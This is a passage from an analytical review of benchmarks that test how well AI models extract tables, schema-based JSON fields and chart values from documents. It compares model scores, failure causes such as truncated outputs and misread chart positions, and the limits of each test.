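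Xiao and colleagues' test offers another way to check whether uniformity always makes tables easier, because it gives each table a single label for its main difficulty. In tables labeled "large", size is a bigger problem than structure or print. Another label marks tables full of highly similar patterns. If uniformity always helped, models should do well on both kinds of table.

| Model | All 916 tables | 51 large tables | 57 tables with similar patterns |
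|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.8 | 92.3 | 76.1 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 85.0 | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| GLM-OCR | 79.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 54.4 | 32.9 | 36.5 |

Qwen3.5-397B, a large general model, does far better on the large tables than on the rest, as the explanation predicts, but DeepSeek-OCR-2, a small model, does far worse on them. On tables with similar patterns, three of the four models score below their average, perhaps because it is easy to skip or repeat a row that looks like its neighbors. So uniformity can make the layout easier to read but the rows harder to track. The groups of tables are small. Xiao and colleagues also chose the tables by looking for failures in four models, including Qwen3.5-397B, so the overall average used for comparison comes from a deliberately difficult set.

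Table size itself does lower the accuracy of smaller models. Xiao and colleagues had a general VLM cut large tables along natural gaps, give the pieces to a specialized parser, improve the image where necessary and correct the result. This raised the scores of three parsers by 5 to 6 points on the large tables. In a separate test on hard tables, cutting alone raised PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's score by 3.2 points on the 178 tables that the VLM divided. Cutting at fixed positions lowered the scores, presumably because some cuts went through cells or separated rows from their headers.

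GriTS scoring may also explain part of the cell-count result. A model that gets the header row wrong loses a sixth of the cells in a six-row table and a thirtieth in a thirty-row table, so its score would rise with table size even if it made the same mistake each time. The share of flawless tables would not rise for this reason, but the POTATR paper reports only GriTS by cell count.

### Models from the second half of 2026

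The newest table scores come from *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which LlamaIndex published in November. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 on tables, Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.8 on its low setting, and LlamaIndex's own best parser scored 94.6. The test has 1,753 pages with tables, including 373 with dense tables and 149 with complex headers.

The average of 94.1 can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Flash's 89.9, because the measure has changed. The old measure deducted points in 80% of trials in which the output differed only harmlessly from the ground truth. The new one is designed to deduct at least ten points for any error that could give a reader a false fact, such as a changed figure or one moved to another column. If it always did so, an average of 94.1 could result from complete failure on 6% of the pages or from one serious error on each of as many as 59% of them.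 Dense tables count for an eighth of the result, so a model could do considerably worse on them and still have a high average. ParseBench-2 also scores each page separately, so it doesn't show whether the newer models are better at continuing a table across a page break.

Small differences between models deserve little weight in any of these tests. When Smock and colleagues drew random samples of 500 pages from their results, models with neighboring ranks swapped places about a quarter of the time. Horn and Keuper's test and the original ParseBench are both about that size.

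### Length, layout and topic change together

The long tables in PubTables-v2 differ from the short ones in more than length. They are more likely to contain a merged cell, their columns may be narrower, and a thirty-row table in a medical article may well list patients or genes, whereas a short one summarizes results. Any of these differences could explain why a model does worse on the long tables. Even if it does equally well on both, length may still make tables harder to read, with an easier layout making up for it.

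Comparing results across tests does not isolate the effect of table length, because the tests also differ in subject matter. PubTables-v2 uses biomedical articles, Horn and Keuper's test uses papers from other sciences, and ParseBench covers insurance and finance. Soric, Gracianne and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific Documents* that extraction methods generalize poorly even between collections of scientific documents. A model that copies tables of gene names well may therefore do badly on an insurer's rate table of the same size. To measure the effect of length alone, a tester has to change the number of rows while keeping the content and style fixed, which is possible with artificially rendered tables but not with tables collected from real documents.

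## Tests that ask for hundreds of values from one document

Many companies need particular facts from a document, in a form their software can load, rather than a copy of its tables. A bank, for instance, might want the borrower, the amount and the interest rate from each of its loan agreements. It lists these fields in a schema, along with the type of value each takes, and the model fills them in. The output is usually in JSON, where the analyst's figure for Asia could appear as `{"region": "Asia", "revenue_2025": 268}`. A short document may have hundreds of fields to fill and a long one only a few, so these tests can help separate the effect of long input from that of long output.

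### Loan agreements and company filings

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from late 2025 on 35 PDFs with 2,076 pages in total. Three annotators spent 68 hours writing out the 12,867 correct values. The researchers, from the AI company Contextual AI, sent each PDF through the model maker's own service, with the schema and a short instruction to return only JSON.

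An output is valid if a program can parse it and it conforms to the schema. If an output is invalid, all its fields count as wrong. In a valid output, each field has its own scoring rule. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by up to 0.1%, and another model judges whether free text has the same meaning as the expected answer.

| Document type | Documents | Average pages | Fields | Tokens in a correct answer | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
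|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 10 | 137 | 13 | 900 | 40 of 60 | 56% |
| Research papers | 6 | 42 | 16 | 25,400 | 14 of 36 | 21% |
| Résumés | 7 | 3 | 31 | 3,200 | 26 of 42 | 18% |
| Sports results | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3,400 | 27 of 30 | 13% |
| Company filings | 7 | 60 | 369 | 24,400 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The credit agreements are the longest documents, yet GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro got 81 to 87% of the fields right. The 56% in the table is lower because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which could not load the agreements. The filings are less than half as long, but no model produced a valid output for any of them.

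Across all 210 attempts, 107 outputs were valid and 4.6% of the fields were correct. That percentage is low mostly because the models failed completely on the filings, which account for 84% of the fields scored. Without the filings, 28% of the fields would be correct.

### Why 103 outputs were invalid

| Cause | Outputs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 | GPT-5 (22), GPT-5.2 (14), Gemini 3 Pro (5) |
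| Trailing comma | 31 | Claude (19), Gemini (12) |
| Document over the page limit | 20 | Claude |
| Output cut off | 9 | Gemini (7), Claude (2) |
| Input over the context window | 2 | Claude |

None of these causes is a misread value. Strict JSON parsers reject a trailing comma, which is a comma after the last item, as in `{"asia": 268,}`, but a few lines of code can remove it. This fault alone invalidated 20 of the 42 outputs for company filings. Ferguson and colleagues scored those outputs zero without repairing them, so the models may have read much of the filings correctly.

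Claude's zero on credit agreements is not evidence of how well it reads them, because Anthropic's service at the time rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. One agreement has only 97 pages and probably exceeded the context window instead. The page limit had risen to 600 by mid-2026.

The empty responses are harder to explain. GPT-5 returned nothing for six of the seven résumés, including at least three of the four one-page ones, so this failure doesn't require a long document or a long answer.

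Small models can also read a document well but score poorly because they get the output format wrong. *VAREX* (2026), a test on single-page forms, found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters often returned a copy of the schema instead of filling it in. Qwen3-VL-2B broke the required format on 56% of the page images. Yet one 2-billion-parameter model got 91.5% of values right on the documents where it followed the format.

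Newer models still break schemas given in the prompt. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which does not test document reading, 5% of GPT-5.6 Terra's outputs and 21% of Claude Sonnet 5's failed a strict check. More than half of Sonnet's failures were valid JSON wrapped in formatting marks, and without these failures its rate was 10%.

Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9% accuracy among outputs in a valid format, but warn that these come disproportionately from the easier documents. The figure also doesn't match their other counts. The 107 valid outputs cover 1,874 fields, of which 844 were correct, or 45%. An accuracy of 72.9% would require a denominator of about 1,160, so the calculation apparently leaves out fields that the main score includes. The score for sports results is low partly because the scoring of lists penalizes a difference in structure even if most of the athletes'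 individual values are right.

### Structured output mode

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode designed to prevent format errors. The user sends the schema as a setting of the request instead of including it in the prompt, and the service compiles it into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at each point in the output. The model still computes a probability for every token, but the service rules out those that would break the grammar before the next token is chosen. If the schema requires a number after `"revenue_2025":`, the model can't output a word there. After the last field, the grammar allows only a closing brace, which prevents a trailing comma. The grammar can't prevent wrong values, such as 286 instead of 268, or stop a long output from reaching the service's length limit.

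Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts in this mode, and the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. They suggest two reasons for the drop besides outright rejection of schemas: following a complicated grammar may interfere with reading, and a model that must fill in every field can't skip a difficult section.

The counts suggest that rejected schemas explain nearly all of the drop. Each provider supports only some features of the schema language, and all three rejected the résumé schema. Those rejections removed 26 valid outputs, compared with a net loss of 30 overall. Claude also lost its seven valid outputs on research papers. On the schemas that the GPT and Gemini services accepted, valid outputs rose slightly, from 64 to 67.

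The only evidence that the mode harms reading is GPT-5's score on credit agreements, which fell from 87% to 70%. That is a loss of 22 fields, about as many as two unusable outputs would lose. A correct answer for these documents takes fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the drop can't come from following a grammar through a very long output. Scores for the other three models that could load the agreements changed by less than four points, and two of them rose. On research papers, GPT-5.2 rose from 6% to 51% and GPT-5 from zero to 32%.

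Experiments on constrained decoding, the technique behind this mode, have produced conflicting results on accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) finds that most of the accuracy loss comes from requesting a format in the prompt, and that also enforcing it makes little difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the reverse: enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, while the request alone changed it by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), enforcement raised the accuracy of six small Qwen models by one to three points on a letter puzzle with JSON answers.

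*Lot Machine* (2026), the closest of these comparisons to document extraction, had models extract the items for sale from auction catalogs. Enforcing the schema slightly improved most models' scores, and the compressed models that the researchers ran on their own machines produced no valid JSON without it.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests the results are mixed because format enforcement helps when it removes syntax errors but hurts when it turns a visible format failure into a valid but wrong answer. For someone loading financial data, the wrong answer is worse, because the software will reject broken JSON but accept a wrong figure in the right format.

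### Is output length the main limit?

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output length limits the models more than input length does. The results on credit agreements support part of this conclusion. Four models found most of the 13 fields in agreements of up to 218 pages, so long input alone did little harm, as expected from the arithmetic. But these PDFs contained a text layer, so the result is weak evidence of how well models read long documents from images.

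The evidence that long outputs cause the failures is weaker. Filings have by far the most fields and also need very long answers, so comparing them with credit agreements can't separate the effect of the number of fields from that of answer length. Research papers have only 16 fields, but their long reference lists make the average answer about as long as a filing's. Models produced valid outputs in 39% of attempts on papers and in none on filings, so length can't fully explain the failures.

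The GPT results on papers are another reason to doubt that answer length explains the failures. Both models improved greatly in structured mode, although the correct answers were just as long. Without structured mode, GPT-5 failed on both a nine-page paper whose correct answer takes 815 tokens and a long survey whose correct answer takes 91,261.

The length of a correct answer for a filing is uncertain because the paper gives an average of 24,418 tokens in one place and figures averaging about 2,900 in another. The higher figure is more plausible, since each filing has about 1,300 values and the lower one would allow only about two tokens per value, with no room for field names.

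With only five document types, differences in subject and layout could also explain much of the pattern. Better evidence comes from an unrelated test also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which covers 370 documents of 67 types. LlamaIndex created this test too, and its own product ranked first. The test compares single model calls with coding agents, in which a model can reopen the document, write and run programs, and correct its output before submitting it. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent and Claude Code is Anthropic's. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

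| System | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 88 / 88 | 84 / 27 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, one call | 77 / 78 | 71 / 34 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96 / 96 | 94 / 79 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90 / 90 | 89 / 88 |

In this scoring, a misread value lowers precision and recall equally, while a missing record lowers only recall. Gemini's precision barely changed on long documents but its recall fell by 61 points, so it mostly left records out. Long input does not seem to be the main reason. When the schema asked for few values, typically 35 from 25 pages, Gemini scored an F1 of 88%, the same as on short documents. On 12 documents with tables of more than a thousand rows, it scored 1.5%, while Claude Code scored 88%.

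Zhang and colleagues also found that some models can now handle a schema with hundreds of fields. Their forms for US income tax returns have more than 1,300 fields, although many are blank and a model gets credit for leaving them blank. Codex with GPT-5.5 returned an output for every document with a schema of more than 150 fields and scored 90%. Qwen3.6-35B scored 88% in a single call. Google's service rejected all of these schemas, even one with 152 fields, so Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero.

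Service limits may also explain why three Claude models of different sizes, each called once, all scored between 30% and 32% on the full test, while Opus 4.8 scored 87% in Claude Code.

### Outputs that stop early

The longest documents are in micro1's *LongExtractionBench*, from mid-2026. Reducto, a document-extraction company, commissioned the test and designed much of its method, and Reducto's own product ranked first on the test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the answer key, and human annotators reviewed the disagreements and a sample of the remaining answers. This process could favor GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested.

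The 225 documents average 358 pages. Their schemas have about 44 fields each, but these fields repeat down long tables, producing about 88,700 values per document. At the three tokens per value estimated earlier for a 40-page table, each document would require about 266,000 tokens of output.

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 112 documents, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 116 and GPT-5.5 completed 198. Output limits cut off 66 of Gemini's answers and 67 of Claude's. Google's service also rejected the schemas for 32 documents. All 27 of GPT-5.5's failures occurred because the document and schema did not fit in its context window.

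GPT-5.5 never reached its output limit, but its completed answers contained on average 53% of the rows. In the rows it returned, 96% of the values were correct. On the 61 documents that every system completed, it still missed 22% of the rows, so the hardest documents don't fully explain its low recall. Nothing in the format of its answers would have alerted a user to the missing rows.

*LongArray-Extract* (Reyhan, Bajor and Hao, 2026) describes the same behavior on 45 PDFs with long lists of bank transactions, medical events and legal claims. Many systems did well up to about 200 rows. On longer lists, models that were called only once left off the final rows, returned a selection from the middle or closed the JSON before the list was complete. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 83%. Extend, the company behind the test, reports 99% for its own product, which splits the document into parts and checks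 the combined result.

A model that stops partway through a table fails differently from the one in the simple arithmetic, which attempts every cell and gets a small share wrong. If a model copies 500 of 1,000 rows perfectly and stops, its accuracy on the copied cells doesn't show how much of the table is missing. Comparing the number of rows in its output with a count from the document would catch the error without checking any values.

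### Coding agents in late 2026

The newest results come from LlamaIndex's second test, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026). Because of context and output limits, the test excluded models called only once. It covered coding agents and commercial extraction services, using 100 artificial documents with 144,141 values in total. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 got every value right in 61 documents, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 59. Their average F1 scores were 93% and 96%, respectively.

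Long output is no longer the main difficulty for these agents. One group of 22 documents requires about 5,500 values per document, and both agents had an F1 of at least 97% on it. Another group of 12 documents requires only about 34 values per document, but the agent has to calculate them using rules stated elsewhere in the document. Astra scored 89% on this group and Opus scored 61%. In one of these documents, a broadcaster's report, overlooking a cap on a single row would make 21 of the 35 values wrong.

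Systems with high average scores still make errors in long outputs. Of the 22 documents with the most values, Opus got only 36% completely right and Astra 27%. The test is deliberately difficult, since Zhang and colleagues selected documents on which trial systems had failed, including some systems in the final comparison. The agents also had up to three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, Opus's average F1 would have fallen from 93% to 75%.

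## Tests on charts

A table prints every value it contains, while a chart may only draw them. If the analyst's report shows revenue as bars with 412 and 268 printed above them, a model can find Asia's revenue by reading text. Without those labels it has to locate the end of the bar and the nearest marks on the axis, then estimate the position in between:

value = lower mark + (height above the lower mark / distance between marks) × (difference between marks).

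Suppose the revenue axis runs from 0 to 500 million over 300 pixels, with a mark every 100 million, or 60 pixels. Asia's bar ends 41 pixels above the mark for 200 million, so its value is 200 + 41/60 × 100, or about 268 million. An error of two pixels changes the result by more than 1%. One of Claude's 28-pixel squares spans 47 million, so the model has to locate the end of the bar to within a small fraction of a square.

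*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) traces evidence of the weakness back to ChartBench, a 2023 test on which accuracy dropped sharply when charts had no printed values. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, still had the weakness. In the comparison by He and colleagues described earlier, its average error was more than five times as large without printed values as with them.

### From ChartQA to ChartMuseum

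ChartQA, published in 2022, pairs real bar, line and pie charts with questions written by people or generated by software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its contemporaries largely solved it in 2024, and frontier models now score around 90%. Scores on such tests could hide models' trouble reading values from the drawing, because many of the questions depended more on text. *ChartMuseum* (2025) criticizes earlier chart tests in general for this. It also reports that models with high scores on those tests did poorly on purely visual questions about artificial charts, while people answered the same questions almost perfectly.

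Three harder tests followed ChartQA. The scores for July 2026 come from Garre and colleagues.

| Test | Charts / questions | Score around release | Best score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (2024) | 2,323 / 11,615 | 47.1% (GPT-4o, reasoning questions) | 93% |
| ChartQAPro (2025) | 1,341 / 1,948 | 55.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 72% |
| ChartMuseum (2025) | 928 / 1,162 | 63% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 86% |

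CharXiv uses charts from scientific papers. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, each chart has four descriptive questions, built from 19 templates, and one free-form reasoning question. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions, which cover a chart's basic elements, but only 47.1% of the reasoning questions, which require combining information from several parts of the chart. People got 80.5% of the reasoning questions right, and the best models now appear to do better.

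A score of 93% on a public test may overstate the models' ability, though. Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, has extended CharXiv with a private version. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on the private version, and three other models lost 9 to 11 points. The models may have memorized public questions, or Mercor's questions may be harder. The four models' scores were up to 2.5 points apart on the original but within 0.2 points of each other on the private version, so small differences on the original are no longer a good guide to which model reads charts better.

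ChartQAPro added dashboards and infographics from 99 sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly solved ChartQA, answered little more than half of the ChartQAPro questions correctly. ChartQAPro has remained more difficult for models than the other two tests, even though it accepts numerical answers within 5% of the correct value.

Of the chart tests, ChartMuseum most clearly shows the gap between reading a chart's text and reading its visual elements. Thirteen computer science researchers wrote its questions about charts from 184 websites and sorted them by what a reader needs to look at. On the *ChartMuseum Leaderboard*, GPT-5 scored 88.6% on questions answerable from text and 53.7% on visual ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.6% and 50.6%, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.5% and 19.4%. People scored 98.2% on the visual questions, higher than their 93% overall.

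The visual scores must have improved a great deal since then. The leaderboard's overall scores are consistent with about half of the test's questions being visual. If so, a model that scores 86% overall must get at least 72% of the visual questions right, even if it gets all the others right.

Developers have started to drop these tests. Anthropic used all three in its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Fable 5, but replaced them with Chartography in its September evaluation of Fable 5.1.

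### A hundred charts from professional work

Garre and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. Their test, Chartography, has 100 charts of kinds that ordinary tests rarely include, such as survival curves from medical trials, contour maps, price charts from financial markets and plots of three-dimensional surfaces. Clinicians, engineers, scientists and financial professionals chose or drew the charts and wrote one question for each. Every question came with an answer and all the steps leading to it, which three more experts then checked.

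How precisely a person can read a chart depends on its gridlines, the thickness of its curves and its resolution. A fixed tolerance would not account for this, so the experts set their own ranges for 51 of the answers. On one contour map of wind speeds, any answer from 140 to 150 miles per hour counts as correct, while on a growth chart with fine gridlines, the range is only half a centimeter either way. Another 25 answers are exact numbers and 24 are categories, such as a set of directions. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right.

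Each model received the question and the image in one message, with no tools for cropping, zooming or running code. It answered every question 20 times, for a total of 2,000 answers per configuration, and the score is the share that passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the answers against the experts' ranges without seeing the charts. It was also one of the models tested, but grading against an accepted range leaves little room for bias toward its own answers.

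In July 2026, Garre and colleagues tested 30 configurations of 18 models. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 45.0% at its highest reasoning setting, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 35.9% and Claude Fable 5 with 34.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.9% and Mistral Large 3 scored 9.0%.

Shrinking the images can't explain most of these failures. The median chart has 0.66 million pixels, or about 840 of Claude's squares, well within the limits of even its older models. Some charts were probably hard to read because the original files were small; the narrowest is 310 pixels wide.

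The score of 45.0% has a margin of 1.1 points, which seems to cover only the chance variation between repeated runs on the same charts. If every answer had the same 45% chance of passing, the margin would be twice as wide. The narrow margin suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol passed some charts nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, so asking again would seldom help. The score therefore depends much more on the choice of charts than on the number of runs, and a new set of 100 similar charts could easily shift it by eight points in either direction.

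### What the models got wrong

Garre and colleagues read failed answers and found a few recurring kinds of error, but they don't report how often each kind occurred.

In one kind of error, the model misses a faint or thin element. A Sankey diagram shows flows, such as energy or materials, as bands whose width represents the quantity, so small flows are thin. In one such diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it, and all failed the task. This kind of omission is harder to notice than a dropped table row because a diagram has no row count to check against.

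Models also frequently find the right curve but misjudge its position. One question asks for the 50th-percentile (median) height of a four-year-old girl, to the nearest half centimeter. The answer is 101.0 cm, and the accepted range is 100 to 101 cm. One model followed the correct curve but answered 101.5 cm.

That is an error of half a percent, and ChartQAPro's 5% tolerance would have accepted anything from 96 to 106 cm. The accepted range is not centered on the paper's answer: a reading one centimeter too low passes, but one half a centimeter too high fails. Surge AI's launch announcement gives the answer as 100.5 cm, the middle of the range. Even experts evidently find it hard to read this value to the half centimeter. The case is better evidence of how strict the test is than of a serious misreading.

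Other position errors were larger. Models read a peak two gridlines too low or placed a location in the neighboring band of a contour map.

Models also make comparison errors. A wind rose is a circular chart with one spoke per wind direction, divided into segments by wind speed. In one test question, a model had to name the three directions on a wind rose that had winds above 8.5 meters per second for the longest time. The correct answer is south, south-southwest and west. One model gave three neighboring directions, south, south-southwest and southwest, although strong winds almost never came from the southwest. It missed the longer segment for west. The answer would score 0.67 with F1, but here it scores 0.

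Surface plots produced some of the lowest scores. In a flat picture of a three-dimensional surface, a single spot can correspond to many combinations of coordinates. A trained reader finds the right one by following the gridlines drawn in perspective. Measuring distances on the page doesn't work, because the same distance can represent different amounts in different parts of the plot. None of the models followed the gridlines, and their answers scattered around the true values.

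Another kind of failure has less to do with seeing. For example, an engineer must lay a riprap apron, a bed of loose stones, where a 48-inch pipe discharges 73 cubic feet of water per second. The design chart has a curve for each pipe diameter that gives the apron's length, but the 48-inch curve starts above 73 cubic feet per second. Standard practice is to use the curve's lowest plotted length, 26 feet, and add the pipe's 4-foot diameter to get the apron's width, 30 feet.

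Many models extended the curve beyond its end instead. One got a length of about 32 feet, then added three times the diameter, a formula that Garre and colleagues say it invented, and answered 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have put the answer outside the accepted range of 29 to 31. The model probably misread the curve as well. The position of the curve's lowest value suggests that the curve rises with the flow, and if so, extending it downward should have given less than 26 feet. A model that read the chart perfectly could still fail this task if it didn't know the convention, so a Chartography score measures professional knowledge as well as chart reading.

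Many tasks also require several readings. If a question takes four, and a model gets each within range 82% of the time, it answers correctly only 45% of the time. At 93% per reading, it would succeed 75% of the time. This is a simplification, since the models seem to fail the same charts repeatedly, but it shows how a moderate improvement in reading could raise the score a lot. It also explains why wrong answers can look convincing, since a response may use the right curve, formula and procedure but misread one value.

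### Why more reasoning helped some models and not others

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning to allow. Garre and colleagues tested 12 models at a default reasoning setting and a higher one. The median gain from the higher setting was 4.5 points, and individual models ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 15.5.

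| Model | Default | Higher setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% | +15.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 31.0% | +2.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% | 24.4% | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% | −0.6 |

Garre and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to perception. Reasoning helps a model choose a formula, keep track of several values and avoid rounding too early, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the chart at the start and doesn't recheck it. In the long answers they examined, models often reasoned at length from a misread value without returning to the chart. Some configurations wrote 20,000 to 30,000 tokens per answer and still scored below cheaper ones.

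The settings probably explain part of the range. Each developer decides what "default" means, so the step up to the higher setting differs between models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are almost level at their higher settings but 14 points apart at their defaults, most likely because GPT-5.5 already reasons a good deal by default and has less to gain. The changes for Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.3 (which gained 1.2 points) are too small to distinguish from chance.

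GPT-5.4's score more than doubled with longer reasoning, which is hard to explain if perception sets a fixed limit on the score. Either many of its errors at the default setting came from calculation or missing knowledge, or longer reasoning sometimes improves how it reads the image. Tools give a model a more direct way to look again. When Claude Fable 5.1 could crop images and run code, its score rose from 42.6% to 86.2% in Anthropic's tests.

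### Tasks that models had already failed

Surge AI ran candidate tasks on frontier models and kept only those that at least one model failed in a meaningful way. This makes the test more useful for comparing strong models, but its scores don't estimate how often a model reads a professional chart correctly.

Suppose the experts had submitted 250 good tasks, and every model in the screening had passed the same 150. Those 150 would be discarded. A model that passed 45 of the remaining 100 would score 45% on the published test, although it had passed 195 of the original 250, or 78%. Garre and colleagues do not report how many tasks the screening removed, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

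A task was kept if at least one model failed it, so the best model could in principle have passed all 100. The screening also can't have created the errors that Garre and colleagues describe, because no selection of tasks would make every model miss three flows in a diagram if the models could see them.

The screening may also put the models used in it at a disadvantage, because the tasks were chosen partly for those models' weaknesses. A later model with different weaknesses would have an advantage, and this could explain some of the progress since July. There is also no human score to compare with the models' scores. The three reviewers of each task checked the proposed answer, which is easier than finding it.

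### From 45% to 73% in four months

The leaderboard on Surge AI's *Benchmarks* had changed a lot by late November 2026. Anthropic had published its own comparison in *Claude Fable 5.2* on November 9, when it released its newest model. The models used no tools in either set of scores.

| Model | Surge AI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | |
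| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | |

The top four models' scores are too close to rank them. Claude Fable 5.1 has three published scores, the two in the table and 42.6% in Anthropic's September evaluation, and these differ by more than the top four models' scores do.

The change since July is much too large to be noise. GPT-6 Astra scored 26 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly five times the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's higher reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% in Anthropic's September tests, and its successor Opus 5.5 scored more than twice as much. Developers could evidently reduce the models' July limitations without giving them tools.

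It is less clear how far the improvement extends to other charts. Surge AI published all 100 tasks with their answers, so models trained later could have learned some of them. Fable 5.1 is unlikely to have done so, because its training data ends in June 2026, but the top-scoring models may have. The lower scores on Mercor's private version of CharXiv are a reason for caution. Testing on a private set of professional charts would show whether 73% reflects a general skill.

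Even a model that scores 73% fails more than a quarter of the attempts. For a doctor or an engineer, the failure types from July are still the ones to check for, although nobody has published an equally detailed review of the newer models' errors.

### Writing out all the values

Extracting a chart's data differs from answering a question about it because the model has to estimate every value. He and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,600 bar, line, scatter, pie and radar charts containing 33,757 values. A radar chart plots values along spokes from a center. About a fifth of the charts came from real publications, and the rest were artificial. None had printed values. The researchers erased them from the real charts with image-editing software and measured the correct values by hand.

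In a preliminary check, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned 200 charts from ChartQA into tables. It got the rows, columns and headers right in 194 cases and never left out a row or column. For the main test, the models received the finished table with every number blanked out, so that the scores would depend on reading values. Seven of the 11 models returned a usable table more than 97% of the time.

He et al. divide each error by the largest value in the chart. If a model reads Asia's 268 as 248 in a chart where Europe has 412, the error is 20/412, or 4.9%, rather than 20/268, or 7.5%. This keeps tiny values from dominating the average, but makes errors look smaller than a user of the data might consider them. A table the scoring program can't use counts as 100% wrong.

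| Model | All charts | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.1% | 8.8% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 39.7% |

Most models did worst on radar charts, where they have to measure distance from the center along a slanted line. He et al. suspect that such charts are also rare in training data. But the order of difficulty differs between models. GPT-4.1 was the best of the 11 models on pie charts but did worse than several smaller models on bar charts. Someone choosing a model for extraction would have to test it on the kind of chart they need to extract data from.

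The typical mistakes resemble guesses based on what charts usually look like. When a line spiked suddenly, models often repeated the previous value or continued the smooth trend. They misjudged pie slices larger than half the circle and overestimated small values near the center of radar charts. On axes with values above 100,000, they sometimes got the number of digits wrong. A bar of zero height could lead them to misread its value and those after it, much as skipping a figure in a table can shift later ones out of place.

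### Larger charts and later values

He and colleagues split the charts of each type into those with fewer values and those with more. This keeps differences between chart types from distorting the comparison. Nine of the 11 models had larger errors on the larger tables. GPT-4.1's error rose from 6.4% to 8.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 6.9% to 11.3%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 6.4% to 7.0%. He and colleagues conclude that table size has little effect on accuracy, but their results suggest a somewhat stronger effect.

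The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-14B, scored better on the larger charts because they returned usable tables for a larger share of them. Their higher scores don't show that they read more values correctly. An unusable table counts as completely wrong, and InternVL3.5-14B returned a usable one for only 66% of the smaller charts, against 90% of the larger ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same problem to a lesser degree.

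All these tables are small. The charts have nine values on average, so the results don't show what happens with a hundred. A chart with more values is usually both more crowded and longer to write out, so either crowding or length could cause the larger errors.

He and colleagues also divided each output into quarters and found that errors tended to grow from the first quarter to the last. They suggest that errors accumulate because a model relies partly on the values it has already written, which is consistent with the arithmetic for long tables.

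The paper's own preliminary experiment makes it less certain that accumulating errors are the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no more accurate when asked for one value at a time, which keeps mistakes from accumulating. The later values may just be harder to read. In a stacked bar chart, for instance, the first segment starts at zero, while the height of any other segment is the difference between two positions. The experiment covered only one model and 50 charts, so it can't rule out accumulation. A better test would be to have models fill in the same tables in reverse order. If errors accumulate, the values that originally came first should then be the less accurate ones.

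### Training a model to read positions

He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to read positions. They first trained it to give the coordinates of a single point on a pair of axes or a circular grid, then to turn whole charts into tables. Its average error fell from 16.0% to 4.9%, lower than that of any of the 11 models, and its error on radar charts fell from 25.5% to 3.2%.

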